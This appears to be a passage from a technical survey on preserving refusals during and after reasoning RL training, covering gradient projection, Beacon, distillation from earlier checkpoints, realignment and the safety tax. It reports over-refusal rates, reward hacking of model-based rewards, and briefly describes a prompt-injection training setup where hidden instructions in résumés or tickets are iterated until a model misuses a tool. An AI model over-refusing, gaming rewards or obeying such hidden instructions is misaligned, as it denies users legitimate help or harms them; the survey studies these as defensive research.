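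If g_s is (1, −0.5) and g_r is (0, 2), their inner product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (1, 0). The formula solves a constrained optimization problem, and the coefficient on the g_r it adds, 0.25 here, is the Lagrange multiplier. But the constraint applies to a single step's effect on reasoning, not to the unsafe rate.

Sun and colleagues prove that the corrected safety gradient causes no loss of reasoning reward to first order. Any remaining loss depends on the squares of the step sizes. The guarantee covers only the reasoning problems that the algorithm keeps after discarding those that conflict most with safety.

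NSPO fixes its projection before training, whereas SAVeR² computes a new one at every step. As with NSPO, a developer could swap the roles of maths and safety to protect refusals, by removing the part of each maths gradient that opposes the safety gradient. Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

#### What each part contributes

The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with one part removed at a time. The first three columns measure safety, and the third combines reasoning and answer scores on Beyond Safe Answers.

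| Version | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Beyond Safe Answers | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.6 | 98.4 | 78.0 | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| No reward for identifying risks | 93.7 | 89.6 | 52.1 | 92.2 | 34.9 |
| No reward for harmless content | 78.2 | 66.4 | 46.1 | 90.6 | 34.3 |
| No reward for consistency | 92.8 | 93.2 | 47.9 | 91.8 | 30.1 |
| No reasoning problems | 98.3 | 99.2 | 61.9 | 90.6 | 30.1 |
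| No gradient projection | 98.9 | 97.2 | 68.7 | 90.6 | 32.5 |

The reward for harmless content matters most, but all three make the reasoning much safer. The evidence that projection protects reasoning ability is weaker. With projection, the model solved about 12 more of the 500 maths problems and two more of the 166 coding problems. Even the full method scored six points lower than the original model on LiveCodeBench, so it reduced the safety tax without eliminating it.

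Over-refusal is a bigger problem. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of benign requests, averaged over three tests. After SAVeR² training without benign prompts, it refused 47.7%. Adding benign prompts, with rewards for concluding that a request is harmless and then answering it, reduced this to 22.3%, nearly five times the original rate, but also lowered the average safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%. The safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of the version without benign prompts, so they come with the 47.7% refusal rate.

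Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter R1, using 15,000 prompts and 500 steps. The share of traces that passed on Beyond Safe Answers rose from 38% to 73%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.3 points.

### When every response in a group is unsafe

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response earns the same reward, and this causes particular trouble with safety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, call the problem advantage collapse. Suppose each response to a harmful prompt is safe with probability p and earns 1 if safe and 0 otherwise. A group of G independent responses contains both kinds with probability

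$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every response is safe and that every response is unsafe. If each response has a 2% chance of being safe, only 15% of groups of eight provide a training signal, compared with 28% of groups of 16. The signal is therefore weakest on the prompts where the model most needs to improve. In early tests on Qwen3 and R1 models, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

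DAPO's filter doesn't solve this, since it only replaces such groups. A judge that gives fractional scores doesn't solve it either. If four of eight unsafe responses score 0.01 and the other four score 0.02, normalisation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as if half had been safe. The model then learns from differences that may be only noise in the judge's scores.

Chen and colleagues found a related problem, unsafe diversification, in runs that add a bonus for entropy. When the reward gives no direction, only the bonus and the KL penalty remain. If λ_KL and λ_H are their strengths, and every response within the model's reach is unsafe, the best policy is

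$$\pi^{*}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

When the strengths are equal, α is 0.5, so an unsafe response that was 100 times as likely as another unsafe response becomes only 10 times as likely. The model gives more varied harmful answers without becoming safer.

#### Beacon's remedy

Beacon, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, changes both the responses the model learns from and the way it treats benign prompts:

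- *Filtering.* The algorithm pairs the response with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the three quarters of pairs with the largest gaps, which is six responses out of eight.
- *Safe examples.* For every harmful prompt, the model also learns to imitate a stored safe response, including its reasoning. This gives it a direction even when all its own responses are unsafe.
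- *Separate rewards.* A reward model scores safety, usefulness and honesty. Harmful prompts use only the safety score. Benign prompts use the average of all three or the safety score, whichever is lower, so a safe but useless refusal earns less than a good answer.
- *A benign-only anchor.* An extra KL penalty towards the original model applies only to benign prompts, where its behaviour was already acceptable.

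Beacon's anchor leaves out harmful prompts because the original model often complies with them, but its GRPO objective has a separate KL term, with a coefficient of 1.0, that still applies to those prompts. In a maths run that starts from a safety-tuned checkpoint, the harmful prompts would instead be the ones to anchor.

On Qwen3-8B, Beacon reduced the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench to 4.0%, compared with 27.7% for GRPO and 23.2% for supervised training followed by GRPO. Three methods designed to fix advantage collapse in other settings, including GDPO, did no better than GRPO on average. Chen and colleagues trained with one judge and tested with two others and with human graders. The average error stayed close to 2% in each case, so the trained model doesn't seem to have merely learned the quirks of its reward model.

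Tests of the separate parts give a less tidy picture:

| Version | Benign requests refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 10.2% | 24.3% |
| Filtering and safe examples | 14.4% | 49.7% |
| Full method without safe examples | 1.6% | 50.4% |
| Full method without separate rewards | 7.8% | 50.3% |
| Full method without benign-only anchor | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Full method | 1.2% | 50.6% |

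The separate rewards and the benign-only anchor both clearly reduce over-refusal. The role of the safe examples is harder to judge, because adding them to filtering doubled the share of safe responses, but removing them from the full method barely changed it. At least one of the average safety errors that the paper's table gives for each version must also be wrong. With filtering and safe examples, the over-refusal rate alone would push the four-test average above the reported 2.36%.

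#### The same formula for a model that already refuses

P_mix is symmetric, so a prompt that the model refuses 98% of the time is as uninformative as one it refuses 2% of the time. This mostly helps a run that starts from a safety-tuned checkpoint, because the safety reward has more effect as refusals become less frequent, at least until unsafe responses become the majority. At a refusal rate of 99%, only 8% of groups of eight contain both kinds of response, so the safety prompts hardly affect training. If maths training lowers the rate to 90%, the share rises to 57%. A single unsafe response in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, which is a strong correction.

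A developer who projects maths gradients away from the safety gradient would also have little to project against at first, because the reward part of the safety gradient is zero when every response in a group gets the same safety reward. A KL penalty on harmful prompts can still penalise small shifts in token probabilities before any response becomes unsafe, so it complements the safety reward.

### Safety rewards in developers' own recipes

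DeepSeek-R1's second RL stage is the clearest public example of combining safety and reasoning rewards in one run. Responses to maths, code and logic problems earned rule-based rewards, as in R1-Zero. DeepSeek added general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. Each general prompt came from either a safety or a helpfulness dataset, which determined the reward model used to score the response. DeepSeek kept this phase short because it found that more steps with model-based rewards could lead to reward hacking.

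Any refusals that R1's earlier training weakened had to be relearned in those 400 steps, and advantage collapse slows relearning on prompts where safe responses have become rare. Including a few safety prompts from the start would start correcting the decline earlier, while most groups still contain refusals. But it would also give the policy far longer to find flaws in the judge.

More recent reports also describe training on mixtures of tasks, though not always with maths. *A.X K2 Technical Report* says that RL on a single capability often taught the policy to exploit that capability's reward and made it worse at behaviour the stage didn't cover. The developers therefore trained instruction following, human preferences and tool use together, and added safety in later stages. Between stages, they tested the model, wrote new data for its weakest behaviours and changed the proportions of the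 mixture. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA gives a similar reason for training on all of its main verifiable tasks at once. RLHF followed as a separate stage.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, introduces safety before RL rather than during it. Its supervised stage mixes ordinary tasks with examples of refusing and of continuing safely when a risk appears. This gives GRPO a varied starting policy, but RL can erode what the model learned in that stage unless the reward also covers safety.

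*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most useful figures, for a teacher model specialised in alignment and safety. Safety tasks make up a fixed 5% of its RL mix. They include single questions, long conversations, jailbreaks and tasks with tools, and each contains at least one harmful turn. The judge considers the context and scores responses to both harmful and harmless turns. Compared with the supervised model, RL raised the rate of refusing harmful requests by 8.3% but still lowered the rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. A later distillation stage partly reversed the rise in refusals and almost entirely reversed the drop in answers to harmless requests. The developers saw the same pattern in successive versions of the model.

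None of these reports compares the same reasoning run with and without safety prompts. SAVeR² runs a similar test, but it removes the reasoning problems from a safety run rather than the safety prompts from a reasoning run. The experiment would probably need few safety prompts, since in Beam, making 5% of the prompts harmful requests was enough to change refusals measurably.

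## Distilling earlier checkpoints back into the model

Developers can repair a model's safety after reasoning training, instead of rewarding safety throughout the run, by using a checkpoint from before the damage as a teacher. The usual method is on-policy distillation, in which the trained model (the student) answers prompts and the teacher scores every token of its answers. Several large training recipes use it to recover skills that later training stages weakened. Most published results concern skills such as maths and instruction following, so the case for restoring refusals this way is largely an inference.

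### One distillation step

To restore refusals, a step would run like this:

1. The student answers a harmful request.
2. The safety-tuned checkpoint reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. It doesn't write anything itself.
3. The algorithm gives each token an advantage, the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
4. A policy-gradient step updates the student with these advantages, as in GRPO.

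For the token y_t, with student π and teacher π_T, the advantage is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

At any one position, the average of A_t over the student's own choices is minus the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. The gradient of that divergence is

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

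so the policy-gradient step reduces the divergence. (The advantage ignores a token's effect on later tokens, so the method matches the teacher at each point the student reaches instead of directly minimising the divergence over whole responses.)

On-policy distillation is therefore a KL penalty without a reward. Each sampled token gets the same weight as under the corrected penalty described earlier, β log y, with β = 1 and the teacher as the reference. With no reward to balance against the penalty, the optimum on these prompts is to match the teacher. Distillation can't slow reasoning RL because it happens afterwards, and developers can limit it to prompts where they want the old behaviour. It can still damage reasoning, so the prompt set should also include maths problems, with the reasoning-trained model as the teacher for those.

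Suppose the first token of an answer decides whether the model refuses or complies. The safety-tuned teacher gives the refusal token 80%, but after maths training the student gives it only 20%. The first row below shows the advantages at that point, and the others show how they change as the student changes:

| Student's refusal probability | Advantage of refusal token | Advantage of compliant token |
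|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| 50% | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.17 | +1.39 |

When the student's refusal probability is 20%, it usually samples the compliant token, and the negative advantage makes that token less likely. When it samples the refusal token, the positive advantage makes refusal more likely. A gradient step of size 1 on the log-odds of refusing would raise the refusal probability from 20% to 28%. The updates balance at 80% and lower the refusal probability above that, so the student also learns the teacher's 20% failure rate.

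Distillation doesn't need a varied group of responses, so it avoids the advantage collapse that can stall GRPO. But it is slow when refusals have almost disappeared. If the student assigns the refusal token a probability of only 0.1%, the average update to the token's log-odds is about a fiftieth as large as it would be at 20%. Developers planning a repair should therefore start before refusals become that rare.

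### GLM-5's final stage

Zhipu AI's GLM-5 went through supervised fine-tuning and then three RL stages, for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. According to *GLM-5*, training for different objectives in sequence can gradually erode earlier abilities, so the developers added a final stage, on-policy cross-stage distillation. The teachers are the final checkpoints from the earlier stages. The prompts come from each teacher's RL training set, mixed in unspecified proportions.

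The loss is the same as in the reasoning stage, except that the log-ratio replaces the group-based advantage. It keeps the filter that drops tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training and sampling software. The teacher's probabilities come from the sampling software and the student's from the training software, so small numerical differences can create a nonzero advantage even where the two models are identical in their predictions. The developers plan to compute both sets of probabilities in the training software.

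The teacher replaces the group average, so each prompt needs only one response. The group size falls from 32 to 1, and the batch size rises from 32 to 1,024. If batch size counts prompts, each update still uses 1,024 responses, but they cover 1,024 prompts instead of 32.

The description of this stage gives no before-and-after scores, for safety or anything else. It is also unclear whether the stage covers refusals. The stated aims of the general RL stage are correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality, so the prompts might include few harmful requests. A developer who wanted to restore refusals would have to add such requests and assign them to the safest checkpoint, which might be the supervised one.

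### Several teachers at once

When there is more than one teacher, the algorithm sends each prompt to the teacher for its domain. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an early version in which the student matched or beat the strongest teacher in most domains.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) places distillation in the middle of a series of RL stages, none of which has a KL term. The developers had seen RLVR shorten reasoning traces, which can hurt maths, and RLHF weaken instruction following. For each category of benchmark, they chose the checkpoint with the best validation score as the teacher, so refusals would get a teacher only if the developers tracked a safety benchmark. The supervised data included 4,000 safety examples among more than 20 million, so there may not have been much refusal training to recover. Four more RL stages follow the distillation, and they could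 weaken whatever it restored.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes two rounds of distillation with eleven specialised teachers. For areas without a specialist, the teacher is the student's own post-RLVR checkpoint, so that part of the mix anchors the student to an earlier version of itself. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a mix with 10% for a similar "self-anchor" and 30% for an alignment teacher.

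One of Ultra's eleven specialists is a safety teacher trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In each training task, a user makes a harmless request, but a document such as a résumé or support ticket contains an instruction to misuse another tool. One model rewrites the hidden instruction until a second model follows it, and the developers keep only successful attacks. A program then checks whether the teacher makes the forbidden tool call. This is a useful precedent, but the teacher is a newly trained specialist, not an earlier checkpoint, and resisting hidden instructions differs from refusing a user's harmful request.

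The developers also found that teachers from very different training pipelines combined poorly. They think the student's answers were too unfamiliar for these teachers to score reliably, so they first fine-tuned the student lightly on data similar to the teachers'. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* likewise finds that distillation works only if the two models have compatible reasoning patterns and the teacher can teach the student something new. An earlier checkpoint from the same run should be more compatible than an outside model. But if the checkpoint refuses immediately while the student now reasons for thousands of tokens, the checkpoint's scores may be unreliable too.

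### Replay during training or recovery afterwards

The closest test of restoring safety is in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026). Qiu taught DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B five domains in turn: logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following. Each stage distilled a public expert model into the student in about 20 steps. The safety expert had been trained on the STAR-1 data, and the safety stage used 336 harmful and 336 benign prompts.

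Qiu compared two ways of keeping earlier skills. *Recovery* follows GLM-5 and adds 35 steps at the end, using the checkpoint saved after each stage as the teacher for that stage's domain. *Replay* mixes old prompts into every new stage and uses the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher for those prompts. One version of replay uses seven steps per stage for all earlier domains combined, and the other uses seven for each earlier domain.

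Qiu's safety average combines two sets of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, with the benign prompts in XSTest. Subtracting the benign part gives the third column below. The ranges cover several variants of each method.

| Model | Average of 14 benchmarks | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 35.7 | 14% | 89% |
| Safety expert | 38.5 | 81% | 25% |
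| Five stages, no repair | 42.9 | 12% | 95% |
| Replay, shared steps | 46.7 | 31–38% | 71–83% |
| Replay, seven steps per domain | 49.0 | 67–72% | 16–27% |
| Recovery at the end | 48.6 | 67–72% | 16–27% |
| All five experts at once | 49.0 | 69% | 29% |

Without repair, the model ended no safer than it began, even though only the 21-step instruction-following stage came after safety training. Recovery and the larger amount of replay both restored most of the lost safety but also made the model refuse most benign prompts, as the safety expert did. Doubling the length of recovery lowered the share of benign prompts answered to 13.4%. When Qiu weighted refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones equally, the smaller amount of replay scored better than recovery.

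A model can have a high overall average and still fail on safety. Merging the experts' weights one at a time, with no further training, produced a model that averaged 50.4, higher than any method in the table, but it answered only 19.6% of the StrongREJECT prompts safely.

Replay has the same weakness as a reference reset, because its teacher retains only the behavior that the previous model still had. This experiment doesn't show how much safety would fade over many stages, since only one stage followed safety training. Replay doesn't require developers to store every checkpoint, but giving each domain its own steps eventually takes a lot of compute. Over 15 stages, it would take 735 replay steps, compared with 315 steps of new training.

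This is good evidence that distillation can restore refusals in a small model, but weaker evidence about reasoning RL, because every stage was distillation and Qiu trained most versions only once. The Beam results are less encouraging because distillation kept only part of the increase in refusals that RL had produced.

### A safety teacher without an earlier checkpoint

Developers who have no safe checkpoint can make a teacher by giving a frozen copy of the student extra safety instructions. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this on two families of reasoning models at five sizes. With the same data, it gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than distilling from an outside teacher or from fixed examples that the model had written itself. The largest gain was 8.85 points, for the 1.5-billion-parameter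 R1-distilled model. (*ThinkSafe* also relies on the model's own responses, but filters them and then fine-tunes on them offline.)

These are the most direct results on safety after reasoning training, but they don't show what an earlier checkpoint would add. A prompted copy can teach only the cautious behavior that instructions can still elicit, while an earlier checkpoint may refuse without such instructions.

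Safety distillation has its own problems. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the loss. Erichson and Dong likewise found that their updates were concentrated near the start of the answer, where the model begins to comply or refuse. According to *EOPSA*, the teacher's corrections become unreliable once an answer has begun badly, probably because a model tends to keep complying when the answer so far has complied. *EOPSA* therefore trains only on the tokens that matter for safety. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that training can collapse and traces the collapse to the teacher that has been given written principles. It recalibrates that teacher before distillation.

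### Why recovery is uneven

Distilling from an earlier checkpoint can recover most of the performance a model loses in fine-tuning. Qiu cites a result from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, in which fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79. Distilling from the earlier model on unrelated prompts then raised the score to 83.

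Distillation has worked less well in other cases. In *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) specialised models in role-playing or medicine, then tried to restore their general abilities by distilling from the original model. Plain distillation raised the role-playing model's general average from 41.1 to 52.1, close to the original 56.9. But the medical model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, had fallen from 84.7 to 49.0 during specialisation, and it was 48.1 after distillation.

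Their explanation is that the student rarely samples the tokens it most needs to relearn. They therefore sampled extra answers at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and kept the answers with the strongest positive advantages. Together with a second change, this raised the medical model's IFEval score to 71.5. The same approach might help when refusals have become rare.

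The second change addresses advantages that have the wrong sign. Suppose the teacher gives three good refusals a probability of 30% each, and the student gives one of them 40%. That refusal gets a negative advantage even though it is good. The update is correct if the goal is to copy the teacher exactly, but not if any good refusal will do. Liu and colleagues' filter drops many such updates, but on its own it raised the role-playing model's general average by less than 0.1 points.

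#### Short answers get little weight

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distilled RL teachers for maths, code and instruction following into a 3-billion-parameter student. Plain distillation achieved only 35.6% of the possible gain, measured against the teachers' scores in their own domains. Instruction following suffered most. It supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, while answers in the other two domains averaged about 10,500.

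Refusals are often short too. If 5% of prompts are harmful, refusals average 200 tokens and maths solutions average 10,000, then refusals make up about 0.1% of the tokens. GLM-5's loss avoids this by averaging over each response first, so a short refusal counts as much as a long solution. Gao and colleagues instead gave each domain equal weight, then shifted weight towards domains where the student was still far from its teacher. Along with more frequent updates of the student's probabilities, this raised the recovered share to 83.4%.

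#### Teachers that disagree

Gao and colleagues also tested whether conflict between teachers caused the poor results. They had all three teachers score the same tokens. The highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than a factor of e (about 2.7) on only 0.62% of the tokens. Ignoring the most disputed tokens lowered the student's score, and so did averaging the teachers where they roughly agreed. Conflict therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem in this case.

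That result may not carry over to safety. The three teachers came from the same supervised checkpoint, and none specialised in refusing. A safety teacher and a maths teacher might agree on nearly every token but disagree on the few that determine whether the model helps. Sending each prompt to one teacher avoids direct conflict, but the model could be trained very differently on a benign request about, say, poisons, depending on which teacher receives it.

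#### When the student is already better

A student model can differ from its teacher and still perform as well or better. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' task scores during 200 steps of distillation. The student matched or beat its teacher at 170 of those steps in maths, 80 in code and 129 in instruction following, yet the teacher's token scores kept pushing it to change. The paper's method reduces a teacher's influence as the student catches up and increases it if the student gets worse. It averaged 32.2 on six benchmarks, compared with 31.4 for both plain distillation and Open-MOPD. Open-MOPD's large advantage in Gao and colleagues' experiment may therefore depend on the setup.

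The over-refusal in Qiu's study is a safety version of this problem. Before recovery, the student answered 95% of the benign prompts, but distillation then trained it to refuse too often, as the safety expert did. Developers could reduce this risk by first testing the earlier checkpoint and the student on each kind of prompt. The checkpoint would be the teacher only for the kinds on which it does better, and a frozen copy of the student would be the teacher for the rest.

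## Retraining for safety after reasoning RL

Developers can also train for reasoning without a reference model, safety prompts or extra rewards, then restore refusals with a separate round of safety training, called realignment. Realignment can reduce reasoning performance, a loss known as the safety tax. In published experiments, this loss ranges from nothing to more than the whole gain from reasoning training, and it depends largely on where the answers used for realignment come from.

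### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined the term "safety tax" in *Safety Tax*. They studied a two-stage pipeline modelled on DeepSeek-R1's, in which reasoning training is followed by safety training. For the first stage, they downloaded three finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning models rather than training their own. For the second, they fine-tuned all the weights for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions with written answers.

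They compared two sources of answers. Their own dataset, DirectRefusal, gives each question a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The alternative was a sample from SafeChain, in which a long chain of thought comes before the answer. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, with harmful answers measured on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
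|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, instruction-tuned | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's average reasoning score by 31 points, to below the instruction-tuned model's score. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points, but it left the rate of harmful answers nearly twice as high as before reasoning training.

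Safety training can reduce reasoning accuracy without making a model safe. On LIMO-32B, training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points while the harmful rate stayed at about 30%. On the R1-distilled model, it lowered the score by only one point and the harmful rate from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's reasoning also came from an R1 model, so it resembled text the distilled model had already been trained on.

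They didn't measure over-refusal, although their safety data contained only harmful questions. All three models had also learned to reason by imitating written solutions rather than through RL. In Cho and colleagues' tests, this kind of imitation damaged safety much more than RLVR did, so a repair after RLVR may need to change the model less and have fewer drawbacks.

### Reasoning copied from another model

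Three well-known datasets train models to reason safely by imitating DeepSeek's R1 models. SafeChain has about 40,000 examples, and STAR-1 has 1,000. For STAR-1, R1 wrote answers with safety policies in its prompt, and a language model selected the examples from those answers. For RealSafe-R1, the prompt required R1 to refuse explicitly whenever it detected a harmful aim while reasoning.

More data of the same kind helps little. *R1-ACT* (2025) compared training a 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model on the full SafeChain set with training it on 1,000 of the set's examples. With the full set, 62.3% of responses were unsafe, compared with 66.4% with the 1,000 examples, but the average reasoning score was 5 points lower. The paper proposes its own set of about 1,000 examples, in which the model works out what the request means, judges whether it is harmful, and then responds.

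Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, tested the datasets against jailbreaks. The table gives the share of safe responses, averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and six sets of jailbreaks:

| Training | R1-distilled Qwen 14B, plain | R1-distilled Qwen 14B, jailbreaks | Qwen3-14B, plain | Qwen3-14B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 21.9% | 93.6% | 20.8% |
| None, safety rules in the prompt | 99.9% | 84.4% | 100% | 83.8% |
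| SafeChain | 79.3% | 58.1% | 76.6% | 23.7% |
| STAR-1 | 98.6% | 56.6% | 99.6% | 62.5% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 99.7% | 84.2% | 100% | 86.2% |
| STAR-S | 99.9% | 93.6% | 100% | 94.2% |

STAR-1 was almost perfectly safe on plain requests, but about 40% of jailbreaks still worked. SafeChain made Qwen3-14B less safe on plain requests. RealSafe-R1, which Wu and colleagues rebuilt from its published prompts, scored within a few points of untrained models with safety rules in their prompts. It responded safely only 35% and 42% of the time to one attack that hides the request in encrypted code.

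STAR-S trains the model to follow safety rules without having them in its prompt. The model first answers with the rules in its prompt, sometimes continuing from a flawed beginning taken from its own unsafe reasoning. If it fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful. A classifier filters the answers, the original model is trained on those that pass, and the improved model generates the data for the next round. The training answers come from the model itself rather than from R1.

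### The model's own filtered answers

*ThinkSafe* uses a simpler version of self-training:

1. A frozen copy of the reasoning model answers harmful prompts, with an added instruction that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse.
2. The same copy answers benign prompts without the instruction.
3. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, discards the answers it considers unsafe.
4. The model trains on the remaining answers, paired with the original prompts, so it learns to refuse without the instruction.

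The argument for this method concerns how far the training answers lie from what the model would have written anyway. Suppose the model gives an acceptable answer to some prompt with probability α. Discarding its unacceptable answers and rescaling the rest produces a new distribution, π⁺. For any distribution q that contains only acceptable answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi^{+})$$

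This holds because the original probability of every acceptable answer is α times its probability under π⁺. The first term is the minimum KL divergence needed to become safe on this prompt. The second is zero only if q is π⁺, so the model's own filtered answers are the safe target closest to the model in KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues made the same argument about correct answers.

Suppose the model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, gives a reasoned refusal 8% of the time and gives a blunt refusal 2% of the time. Filtering out the compliant responses leaves 80% reasoned refusals and 20% blunt ones, with a KL divergence from the original model of log 10, or 2.30. A teacher that gives 20% reasoned refusals and 80% blunt ones would raise the divergence to 3.13, although both targets always refuse.

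The added instruction can change the mix of refusals as well as their number. If the model then gave the two kinds equally often, the divergence would be 2.53, which is still below the teacher's but no longer the minimum. *ThinkSafe* proves that its targets are closer than a teacher's on average only if the instruction distorts the mix less than the teacher's preferences do. Like the earlier KL guarantees, this one covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't ensure that the model keeps its maths ability.

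The instruction is necessary in practice because a model that nearly always complies produces few refusals to train on. Without it, training on filtered answers left Qwen3-8B's average safety error (over three harmful-response rates and over-refusal) at 21.3%, slightly worse than the original 19.6%. The full method reduced it to 4.5%. But the version without the instruction kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes that filter about 3% of the time, so the filter removed most of the useful examples. Keeping any safe answer would have made the comparison fairer.

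Better evidence that training on another model's reasoning does damage comes from Qwen3-1.7B, whose reasoning average fell by 22.6 points when it trained on safety answers from an R1-distilled model. The two models are similar in size, so the teacher's size can't explain the loss. Removing the reasoning from the refusals also hurt the R1-distilled 8-billion-parameter model. Its safety error rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its reasoning average fell by more than 3 points.

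#### Rewriting existing datasets

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, keep an existing dataset but have the model rewrite it. The model restates each reasoning trace and each answer in its own words. A filter rejects rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or comment on the task instead of doing it, and the original text takes their place. The results for s1.1-7B are:

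| Training data | Reasoning average, original text | Reasoning average, rewritten | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe responses 38.3% of the time. Rewriting reduced the loss in reasoning performance from safety training in all three cases, but a loss of 9 to 16 points remained. In a separate test with 600 examples, rewriting all of them instead of none raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

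The absolute reasoning scores should be read with caution because the tests allowed only 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering, which probably cut off many long solutions. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4%.

### Small adapters and merged weights

Another way to reduce the tax is to limit how the weights can change during the repair. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three R1-distilled models on DirectRefusal with rank-1 adapters. A rank-1 adapter adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 14,000 matrix, this means training 19,000 numbers instead of 70 million.

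The adapted models became about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones and kept reasoning scores close to the originals'. Higher adapter ranks did not improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapters on the middle 16 of its 48 layers worked nearly as well as adapters on every layer, while adapters on early or late layers did worse.

Their explanation is that safety needs few directions of change while reasoning uses many. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the loss on the old task after adaptation is, apart from a small term, at most

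$$C\cdot\frac{r-r_{\text{safe}}}{d}$$

where r is the adapter's rank, r_safe is the rank that safety needs, d measures how many directions the old task uses, and C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. If safety needs rank 1, the adapter has rank 4 and d is 100, the bound is 3% of C. If d is 1.2, the bound guarantees nothing. An experiment fits this pattern. Adapters no longer gave a good trade-off in an ordinary instruction-tuned model, where the old skill was simpler. But the proof assumes that safety and the old task use entirely separate directions, and Zhu and colleagues found a small overlap.

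Xie and colleagues got a conflicting result. They trained a rank-16 adapter on the original DirectRefusal text with compressed base weights, and s1.1-7B became no safer. Five of the model's seven reasoning and jailbreak scores were exactly the same as without the adapter, so the adapter had probably learned very little. When they trained on rewritten text with the same settings, the model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and lost no reasoning ability on average. Adapters can work, but the result depends on the data and training settings. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured neither jailbreaks nor over-refusal, so some of their safety gain may come from blanket refusal.

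#### Averaging with a safe checkpoint

Developers with a safe checkpoint of the same architecture can skip training and average its weights with the reasoning model's:

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reason}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{safe}}$$

At λ = 0.3, every weight moves 30% of the way to the safe model, but behaviour need not change in proportion. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that a blend of an instruction-tuned model and its base is always at least as safe as the base. It tested the opposite direction, moving from a safer model towards a less safe one, and scores on a toxicity test fell to about the base's level. *AlignMerge* (2025), however, cites experiments by Hammoud and colleagues in which common merging methods combined individually safe models into badly misaligned ones.

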